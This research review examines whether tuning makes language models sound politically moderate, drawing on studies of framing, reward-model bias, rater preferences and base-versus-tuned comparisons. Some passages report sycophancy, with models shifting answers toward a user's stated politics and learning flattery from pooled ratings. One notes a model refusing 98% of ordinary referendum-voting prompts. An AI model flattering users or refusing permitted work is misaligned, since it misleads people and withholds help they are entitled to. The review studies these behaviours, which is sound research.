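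| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 67 | 41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 42 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 75 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 43 |

A lean toward "no" should make the last column higher than the first, because answering "no" to the disagreement question endorses the first label. The last column is lower for all five models. Braun reached his conclusion by comparing the "no" answers in that column with how often the model chose the *second* label in the neutral version, even though those answers endorse the first label.

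Compared on equal terms, the models rejected the suggested label more often in both versions. GPT-4o showed this most clearly, endorsing the first label 63% of the time in the neutral version and 42% or 43% in the others. Trouble with negation could explain some of the drop in the last column. Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" 2,279 times when asked if it agreed and 2,004 times when asked if it disagreed, which suggests it partly ignored the difference between the two questions.

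On either reading, these models were not drifting toward the middle or going along with the suggestion in the question. Braun offered no middle option, though, so a drift toward the middle would not have been visible. Braun also used only legal texts, so the result may not carry over to political claims. It is still a good reason not to test a mediator by asking whether it "agrees" that a group supports something. Asking for a percentage avoids the problem.

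### When a response habit looks like a moderate view

A model that agrees with nearly everything can end up with a moderate score. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) provide a way to detect this. They gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 tuned models and compared the results with those from large human samples.

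Their method depends on pairs of opposite items. A nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both is probably showing a habit. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, let F be the average answer to items worded in the direction of the trait and R the average answer to items worded against it. Meyer and colleagues then estimate:

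- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
- response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = +1. Judging by the trait score alone, we would call the model moderately nervous. We can tell only from the response bias that it ignored what the items said. A political questionnaire with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements has the same weakness, because a model that agrees with all of them will score as a centrist.

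Meyer and colleagues found that most models were closer to this pattern than people were. They calculated the correlation, ρ, between F and R across respondents. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in their response habits. The share of the differences due to habit is (1 + ρ) / 2. For nervousness, ρ was −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models, so habit accounted for 9% of the differences among people and 84% among models. Across five personality traits, habit's share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every item. Commercial models showed less response bias than open ones on average, but most of them still showed more than people.

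Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Meyer and colleagues argue that this makes post-training an unlikely cause, since a learned habit of pleasing users should push models in the same direction. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because developers train their models differently, and the study included no base models, so it can't show what the models were like before tuning.

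The method also can't detect a habit of choosing the midpoint, which matters most here. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait score of 3 and a response bias of zero, so it looks like an unbiased respondent with a moderate personality, though it may just be picking the middle box. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They also used no political items, so their results are mainly a warning about how to read a centrist score.

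### Models that follow loaded terms

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a study closer to Smith's "welfare" experiment. They asked ten tuned models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms. One version might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The models answered on a five-point scale in one condition and in free text in the other, and three language models scored the free-text answers.

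All ten models moved toward the side whose terms the question used, in both formats. The average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. The researchers also tried questions that began from opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. The average gap was larger for these, at 1.14 points, although a model may partly have been agreeing with the assumption rather than with a policy.

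Sometimes the terms alone changed which side a model took. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Individual models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Switching was rarer in free text, where estimates for the seven downloadable models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model did the scoring.

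The models' responses also shifted toward the user's politics when the models were told that the user was liberal or conservative. The difference between responses to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open models in that test. The user's age, race, gender and education had much smaller effects.

This is evidence against a fixed pull to the center. A model that always returned to the middle would answer 3 to both versions of a question, leaving no gap. But a weaker pull could coexist with the effect of the loaded terms. Suppose the terms alone would move a model from 2 to 4, and tuning halves the distance of every answer from the midpoint. The model would then answer 2.5 and 3.5. It would still follow the wording, but its answers would be more moderate and the gap would be 1 point instead of 2. Only a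 comparison with the base model could reveal this weaker pull.

A low switching rate is also hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 5.5 may rarely switch because it has firm positions, or because it stays close to neutral whatever the terms.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that the loaded terms are not exact equivalents either. "Illegal" makes a claim about migrants that "undocumented" does not, so a model might reasonably treat the two questions a little differently, as people did in the "welfare" experiments. The study also doesn't identify the cause, because it didn't compare the same model at successive stages of training. The pattern could come from the text the model was first trained to predict, where people who write "illegal immigrants" often go on to argue for stricter rules. Or it could come from preference tuning, if raters like answers that match their own views.

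For a mediator, the direction of the effect would depend on what the group writes. Each question in the study used one side's language, but a mediator usually reads both sides at once, which the study did not test. If the two sides' terms influence the model equally in opposite directions, the statement could come out moderate even though the model has no preference for moderation. If four people write "illegal immigrants" and one writes "undocumented migrants", the same tendency could tilt the statement toward the four.

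Testing a mediator on a group whose members all agree would help separate the two explanations. If five people all want stricter immigration rules and say so in strong terms, the mediator has no opposing language to balance. A model that mainly follows their wording should write a statement that strongly supports stricter rules. If it still writes about the need for balance, the moderation must have come from the model or its instructions.

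## Whether raters and reward models prefer moderate-sounding text

One possible source of such moderation is a preference among raters or reward models for soft wording over blunt wording. This preference wouldn't have to be strong, because preference tuning can make a model almost always use the wording that only a slight majority of raters prefer.

### How tuning amplifies a small preference

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a reward, and the gap between two rewards gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

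- P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. The odds that a rater prefers A are exp(gap). If 60% of raters prefer a balanced answer to a blunt one, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point. At the best possible trade-off between high rewards and a low penalty, the probability of each answer is:

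- tuned probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The odds of the balanced answer against the blunt one are then the starting odds times exp(gap / β). Here, exp(gap / β) equals 1.5 to the power 1/β.

Suppose the starting model gives the balanced answer 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58, and the tuned model gives the balanced answer 94% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and the tuned model gives the balanced answer 36% of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model would give the balanced answer for other splits among the raters.

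| Raters who prefer the balanced answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 65% | 27% | 23% |
| 60% | 94% | 36% | 27% |

With a weak penalty, even a 55–45 split among raters in favor of balanced answers more than triples the share of those answers. The amplification also works in the other direction, so the model almost stops giving balanced answers if only 40% of raters prefer them.

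The example assumes that the model can choose between only two answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and a third answer could beat both. Reward models also reproduce raters' preferences imperfectly. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, developers train them to predict choices accurately, which is a different goal from producing a good language model.

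Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 comparisons in which people talked to two anonymous chatbots and chose between them. Attempts to predict their preferences got no higher than 66% accuracy. The raters favored substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet training a model on their pooled choices would still teach it to flatter. A model could learn to favor balanced wording in the same way, even if most raters mainly wanted accuracy.

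The formula also treats the raters as one population. A 60–40 split could mean that everyone leans slightly toward balanced answers, or that 60% of people always want them and 40% never do. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so the tuned model would behave the same way, but in the second case it would keep giving 40% of its users an answer they dislike.

### Do reward models like vagueness?

"A balanced approach is needed" is vague as well as moderate, and there is direct evidence about vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in how specific they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without detail, then rewrote that version to be concrete again at about the same length. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so the rewriting itself can't explain the result.

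On average, four reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, while people chose it much less often. The reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three commercial LLMs used as judges also favored vague answers more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. This explanation fits the preference for lists well but the preference for vagueness badly. When only one of two training answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models went on to prefer the more structured answer in 89.5% of test pairs. For vagueness, in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the chosen answer alone was vague in 2.1% and the rejected answer alone in 45.8%. So when exactly one answer was vague, raters had picked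 it about 4% of the time, which should train a reward model to avoid vagueness.

Those counts may overstate how much raters disliked vague answers. A language model did the labeling and was told which answer had won, so it may have found fault with the losing answer too readily. But unless the labels are badly wrong, the reward models did not simply copy a human preference for vagueness. They may have learned that raters like answers that cover many points, which the vague rewrites were designed to do.

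The 61% measures how often the vaguer answer scored higher, but the tuning formula depends on how much higher it scored, so the figure shouldn't be used there as if it were a share of raters. Out of 100 pairs, a reward model could score the vague answer slightly higher in 61 and the specific answer much higher in the other 39. Tuning a language model on those scores might then make it more specific.

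The test questions were also far from politics. Most were about research on language technology, which the researchers chose because a vague answer there is clearly a flaw, and the researchers were also the human judges. Vagueness, like ambiguity, also differs from moderate wording. For example, "The whole system has to go" is vague but hardly moderate. The study makes it plausible that reward models favor some kinds of empty text that people don't, but it doesn't show whether they favor cautious political text.

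The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. The researchers gave the reward models extra training pairs in which a vague, jargon-filled or padded answer was marked as the worse one. Afterward the models preferred the vaguer answer 38.5% of the time, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

### What people think of balanced political answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people directly about answers to political questions. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions on each, ranging from neutral to angry, from Reddit posts. Each question got eight answers, five of which were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT wrote the other three as instructed: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced answer with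 a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

The 7,434 participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated one answer, without knowing which model had produced it. Each participant did this for four issues. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). The last column is the simple average of the two sides.

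| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.660 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.670 |

Both sides slightly preferred the answer that agreed with them to the balanced answer. Each side's approval was 0.06, or about 8%, lower for the balanced answer, and more than a third lower for the opposing side's answer. The balanced answer therefore won easily when the two sides were pooled.

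This matters for preference tuning because a reward model learns from pooled choices. It could learn to score balanced answers highest just because everyone finds them tolerable, even if no rater especially liked balance. But based on the averages in the table, a one-sided answer overtakes the balanced one when its side makes up more than about 78% of the raters.

A mediator's group can easily lean heavily to one side, but a reward model trained on ratings from a divided public would still give a higher score to a statement that includes both sides.

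Averages across 20 issues also hide some strong objections. The balanced answer reduced the conservative side's approval by 26% on abortion and the liberal side's by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such reactions were uncommon, though. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided answers and 7% for defaults.

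Participants also rated whether each answer was fair. They rated the balanced answer no fairer than an answer that agreed with them, and on average up to 2% lower. Telling raters to reward fairness might therefore do little to favor balance, unless the raters come from both sides.

Stray and colleagues provide good evidence that a politically mixed group of raters would reward balanced content. However, they did not vary wording separately from content. A balanced answer could contain two blunt paragraphs, one for each side, and it differed from a one-sided answer in what it argued as well as in how it sounded. Participants also rated answers one at a time, while RLHF raters compare two. The study therefore supports the claim that raters reward balanced content more than it supports the first link. Testing that link would require raters to choose between soft and blunt versions of the same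 position.

A balanced answer preserves the disagreement by describing what each side believes. The statements that worry critics of AI mediators, such as "A balanced approach is needed," omit both sides' views. People who approve of balanced answers might well dislike these statements.

### Slant and ambivalence

To study whether people think models take sides, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

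The researchers then prompted the models to be neutral. People saw less slant in the new answers, especially if they were Republicans, and reported more satisfaction. The new answers also expressed more ambivalence, so this result comes closer than most of the evidence to showing a preference for moderate wording. But the prompt changed slant and ambivalence together. Republicans may have liked the new answers because they were less left-leaning, in which case a blunt answer with less slant might have pleased them just as much.

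There is some evidence that ambivalence alone puts people off. *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence* (Dolan, 2024) reports experiments suggesting that people who express mixed feelings about political issues may suffer socially for it. Hedging also made scientific conclusions slightly less credible in the study of generics mentioned earlier. Neither finding settles how raters treat a model's hedges, because readers may expect a person to take a stand and a chatbot to stay out of politics. In the approval study, one participant praised Grok's answer on gun control because it "immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat it".

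### A left lean can coexist with a taste for balance

Some reward models prefer one political side, which seems inconsistent with a preference for the middle. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models, all now old, on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model had the strongest lean, although the models also differed in training data and method. The lean was strong on climate change and slightly reversed on taxes.

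Left-leaning raters probably don't fully explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data on subjects such as basic science, after removing the little political content they found. These models scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers could not identify the cause. Word patterns shared by false and right-leaning statements seemed to explain the result for only one of the four datasets.

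This doesn't rule out a preference for balance, because the test gave the reward models no soft or in-between statements to score. A statement's position and wording can each add to its reward. In this table of invented rewards, a left-leaning position is worth 0.4 more than a right-leaning one, and soft wording is worth 0.5 more than blunt wording.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
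| Blunt | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Soft | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A test that compares left and right in the same style would detect the gap of 0.4 but miss the gap of 0.5. If a starting model wrote each kind of statement a quarter of the time, tuning with β = 0.1 would make it write the soft left-leaning kind about 98% of the time. Its output would seem moderate if judged by tone but left-wing if judged by policy.

The two tastes conflict in the approval study. Compared with GPT's default answer, the balanced answer's approval was 0.08 higher on the conservative side and 0.03 lower on the liberal side. The balanced answer therefore has higher average approval with an even mix of raters, but the default does better if more than about 73% of them are on the liberal side. A group of raters that leans heavily to one side could thus train a model away from balance, the opposite of what the first link predicts.

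A mediator's political lean may be harder to notice when the wording is soft. Group members who would object to "tax the rich" might accept "explore fairer ways to share the burden" without noticing that it leans the same way.

### A learned taste or a deliberate rule?

Developers may also want their models to sound balanced whatever raters prefer. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI, and Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the mandate includes no definition or measure of ideological bias, so technology executives effectively decide. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms and OpenAI's default of presenting several perspectives are two such decisions.

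These policies can affect answers without any training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes and adds to conversations on its website. They gave Claude matching requests about 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A language model then scored the answers for sentiment consistency, which is whether Claude treats both topics in the same tone, and helpfulness consistency, which is whether it does what the user asked without refusing or hedging.

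With the instructions, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully to partially helpful. The instructions made Claude more even-handed and less forthcoming by about the same amount. Someone who used only the website could easily attribute the extra caution to human raters, although it came from a few paragraphs of instructions.

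Phan and colleagues also built a training method that deliberately rewards answers in the political middle. A language model first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning example answer for each topic. A language-model judge then rates each new answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and an answer rated 3 gets the highest reward for balance.

Training on that reward alone would make a model hedge everything, since an answer with no content is perfectly balanced. The researchers therefore multiply the reward by a helpfulness score, which is zero for broken answers, small for noncommittal ones and large for substantive ones. As an example with invented values, suppose the balance reward is 1 at the midpoint and 0.5 one step to either side, and the helpfulness score is 0.2 for a noncommittal answer and 1 for a substantive one. A noncommittal answer at the midpoint then gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, a substantive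 answer one step off the midpoint gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a substantive answer at the midpoint gets 1.

The researchers combined this training with separate training for helpfulness, using roughly 500 prompts for each, on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate test in which users asked for one side of an argument, the share of answers that volunteered opposing arguments barely changed, from 39% to 43%. So developers can train a model to treat left and right more alike without making it much more likely to volunteer opposing arguments.

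The training moved the model's policy choices from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where simulated answers for Joe Biden score −9.4 and those for Mitt Romney score +9.5. The researchers caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position and suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly. The midpoint in their method also depends on the example answers. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the "balanced" answer between them will lean right.

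This procedure produced a more centrist model without using any human rater's preferences, so a moderate-sounding mediator is weak evidence that raters like moderate wording. Topics that neutrality policies don't cover would provide better evidence. A company has no political reason to reward vagueness about language technology, so the reward models' preference for vague answers on that topic probably came from ordinary training. To test whether the same is true of cautious wording, researchers could use reward models trained only on human choices to score pairs of statements that differ only in how cautious they are. Some pairs would be about taxes and others about a subject like pruning apple trees. If the models preferred the cautious versions on both subjects, that would suggest they had learned the preference from human choices.

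## Whether tuned models are more centrist than the models they started from

A bias toward soft wording in raters or reward models affects a mediator only if training passes it on to the language model. Researchers can check this by comparing a base model with its tuned version, and several studies have done so, though mostly for political positions rather than wording. Their results seem to conflict. In some, tuning moves the model toward the political center, while in others the base model starts in the center and tuning moves it left.

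Both can be true of the same model, because "more centrist" can refer to two quantities. One is the average of a model's answers. The other is their spread, or how far the individual answers lie from that average. Suppose two models answer four questions on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right):

| | Answers | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Typical distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
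| Base model | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tuned model | −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5 | −1 | 0.35 | 1.06 |

The base model has the more centrist average, yet every answer from the tuned model is closer to the midpoint. The square of the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the midpoint equals the square of the average's distance from the midpoint plus the square of the spread (standard deviation). Tuning can therefore move the average away from the center and still make the answers milder, if it narrows the spread enough. A mediator deals with one topic at a time, so the distance of individual answers from the midpoint matters more than the average.

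### One model before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. At each layer of processing, the model represents a text as 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned version and fitted a formula that weights these numbers so that Republican tweets score higher than Democratic ones. Given one tweet from each party, the formula scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

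Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and applied the formula to their internal numbers.

| Score | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range of scores shrank to less than a quarter of its original size. The base version's top score came from a single prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, but that prompt doesn't explain the narrowing. Without it, the base version's standard deviation, calculated from the averages in the table, would still be about 0.20, almost three times the tuned version's.

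The text changed as well. The base version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", while the tuned version called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and started a list of arguments. The base version called Medicare for All a disaster, and the tuned version described it as a proposed reform. Such lists are closer to the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study than to a bland line like "a balanced approach is needed".

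Tam also included prompts with no political content, and treats "The best way to cook a steak is" as a case where tuning changed little. Both versions give similar cooking advice, but the base version wrote "to sear it in a pan or on the grill", while the tuned version began with "a matter of personal preference". Neutrality policies don't cover cooking advice, so the hedge looks like a habit from ordinary training, though it is only one sentence. A count of hedges across many non-political prompts would be much better evidence.

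The average score rose from 0.101 to 0.169, further from zero. Taken literally, this would make the tuned version more Republican than the average Republican tweet, which scored 0.080. Tam found nothing right-leaning in the tuned version's text and broke the score down into its parts. About two thirds is a constant that the method adds to every prompt. Most of the rest comes from one internal feature that responds to format, such as numbered items, statistics and citations. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists as activating this feature most, so a formal layout moves the score slightly in the Republican direction.

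Tam attributes the constant, 0.114, to the position of the average congressional tweet. That can't be quite right, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so the average across both parties must be lower than 0.114. Either way, the score is a poor measure of the policies the model supports. The narrower spread and the change in the text are more informative than the average.

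Tuning doesn't seem to have removed the model's ability to write partisan text. When Tam shifted both versions' internal activations toward anti-Biden rhetoric as they wrote, the base version called federal diversity programs a joke, while the tuned version still described what the programs are for. But in earlier work, shifting the activations along the whole partisan direction did change the tuned version's stances. Tam therefore calls the tuned version's neutrality a mask and suggests that it could slip when a conversation reveals the user's politics.

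These results come from one small model, and size may matter. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models leaned further left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. A bigger problem is that Tam fitted the formula only on the tuned version. In the base version, the formula may pick up differences unrelated to party, so some of the wide spread may not be political. Tam acknowledges that settling this would require a second formula fitted on the base version.

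Meta also tuned Llama 3.1 with several rounds of example answers, rejection sampling and DPO, so the comparison can't show which of these taught the model to write balanced lists.

### Neutral answers and forced choices

A simpler test for a pull toward the middle is to offer a neutral answer and count how often each version of a model picks it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports these counts for three model families tested on politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version to 22.1% in the tuned version for Google's Gemma, from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen, and from zero to 11.4% for Llama. These counts are more direct evidence than the test in which Tjuatja and colleagues removed the middle option. Still, a neutral answer may be a way of avoiding the argument, as it can be for people with no opinion.

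The result reverses when the questions allow only "yes" or "no". *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports the average probability that two sizes of Llama assign to "yes" across many political questions.

| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 44.4% | 38.0 |
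| Llama 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 50.4% | 41.0 |

All four averages are fairly close to 50%, but the larger model's spread more than quadruples with tuning. A 50% probability of "yes" means that the model was about as likely to answer "no", which is different from giving a moderate opinion. The larger base model was close to this even split on most questions, while the tuned version usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other.

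Tam uses a similar distinction to explain why so many studies find a left lean when Llama's free text looks neutral. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" can't reply that there are arguments on both sides. In Tam's view, the lean may show only which way the model goes when it can't give a balanced answer. That is plausible, but a model that always goes the same way when it has to choose a side still has some kind of lean, and it could matter whenever a mediator has to choose between two drafts.

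### Did the base models really start in the center?

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models, repeating each test ten times. Most tests placed the chat models left of center. On the Political Compass, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored very close to the center.

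They were also mostly indistinguishable from a set of random answers that Rozado included for comparison. Random answers land near the center on any balanced test, so answering at random would look like reliable centrism. Suppose a test has 60 questions, and each answer counts as −1 if it is left-wing and +1 if it is right-wing. Someone who answers by flipping a coin has an expected average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√60, or about 0.13. Averaging ten attempts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04.

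The base models were probably partly guessing. About 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the permitted answers and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the manual and GPT-3.5 matches agreed for 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive for this reason.

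The same problem affects small tuned models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns against reading scores near the center as centrism, especially for Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B, because a model whose answers don't depend on the questions' content will also score near the center. Giving every question the same answer also produces a score near the center on a balanced test, as it did on Meyer and colleagues' questionnaires. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning*, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

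Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to improve on the usual tests. They used 89 statements, some from the World Values Survey, asked about each in 30 different ways, and let models answer mostly in free text. Their base models also started near the center, and the tuned ones were generally further left. For each side, they subtracted the share of statements a model disagreed with from the share it agreed with. The overall score is:

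- political bias = (result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

If a model agrees with 70% of the statements on each side and disagrees with 30%, its result for each side is 0.4 and its bias is (0.4 − 0.4) / 2 = 0. A model that gives a neutral answer to everything also scores 0. Faulborn and colleagues intended this, since they don't consider a model biased if it argues for both sides. But a base model and a carefully balanced tuned model can then get the same score for different reasons.

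Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly. They also measured the stances in samples of its training documents. Across eight policy issues, the base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main training data, which random answers would be very unlikely to produce.

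A weak lean mixed with a lot of noise fits these results well. Suppose a model's coherent answers average −0.5, but only 40% of its answers are coherent and the rest are random, averaging zero. Its score is 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2. If tuning teaches the model to answer coherently 90% of the time, its score becomes −0.45, even though its coherent answers haven't changed. Researchers would then report that tuning had moved the model left. Rozado also raises the possibility that the lean comes from the original training text and becomes visible only after tuning.

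Tuning data may add to the leftward lean. In the samples that Ceron and colleagues classified, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main training data, 6.3 to 1 in the instruction-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

### Example answers or raters' preferences?

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances models express on political and social topics through each stage of training. Instruction tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the example answers. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of a sample was neutral. Training on WildChat raised one small Llama model's expected probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Another set, Alpaca, mostly expressed support for whatever was being discussed, and models trained on it were less neutral.

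The researchers then tuned the models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answer comparisons, using DPO and two other preference-tuning methods. All three changed the models' stances very little. In this case, the models became neutral mainly by imitating example answers, which is evidence against preference tuning being the cause.

It doesn't rule the idea out, though. GPT-3.5 had itself been through RLHF, so models trained on its conversations may have copied a habit that its raters had rewarded. Also, preference tuning can only teach a model how preferred answers differ from rejected ones. If both answers in most UltraFeedback pairs take the same stance, training on those pairs won't change the model's stance. Pairs that contrast a neutral answer with a partisan one might have a much larger effect.

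Training on example answers can move a model to almost any point between the Republican and Democratic sides. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on three mixtures of partisan examples. The resulting models scored 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 for agreement with the Democratic side, and the paper classes them as Republican, neutral and Democratic. The "neutral" score is an average, so that model could still take a firm side on every question.

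Rozado trained GPT-3.5 on text that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing ideas. The resulting model, DepolarizingGPT, was more convincingly moderate than the base models. It scored near the center because it gave fairly moderate answers, whereas the base models scored there because their answers canceled out.

### How models vote on Swiss laws

Most of these tests ask about general principles or short proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether their results predict how tuned models vote on actual laws. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year, and the parties publish a recommendation on each one, so there is plenty to compare the models with.

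Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. One question is whether the country should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. All 66 models were in a narrow area to the left of the parliament's center.

Nine leading models then voted yes or no on 48 federal proposals from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main test, each model read only the short official summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so Barmettler analyzed the other eight.

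Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated, for each model, the rank correlation between a party's position and its agreement with the model. This correlation is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it always rises. It averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, and it was higher on the referenda for all eight models.

A positive correlation can come from a peak in the center as well as from voting like the right. For example, suppose a model's agreement with the six parties, from left to right, is 50%, 56%, 63%, 72%, 70% and 53%. The correlation is +0.37, even though the model agrees most with the fourth party and much less with the one furthest right. The actual results were closer to this pattern, with five of the eight models agreeing most with Die Mitte, the main centrist party. On the referenda, the models agreed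 with Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more.

Two of the models voted no most of the time. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral rejected 40 (83%). The political direction of the proposals made little difference. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those where it was conservative. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%.

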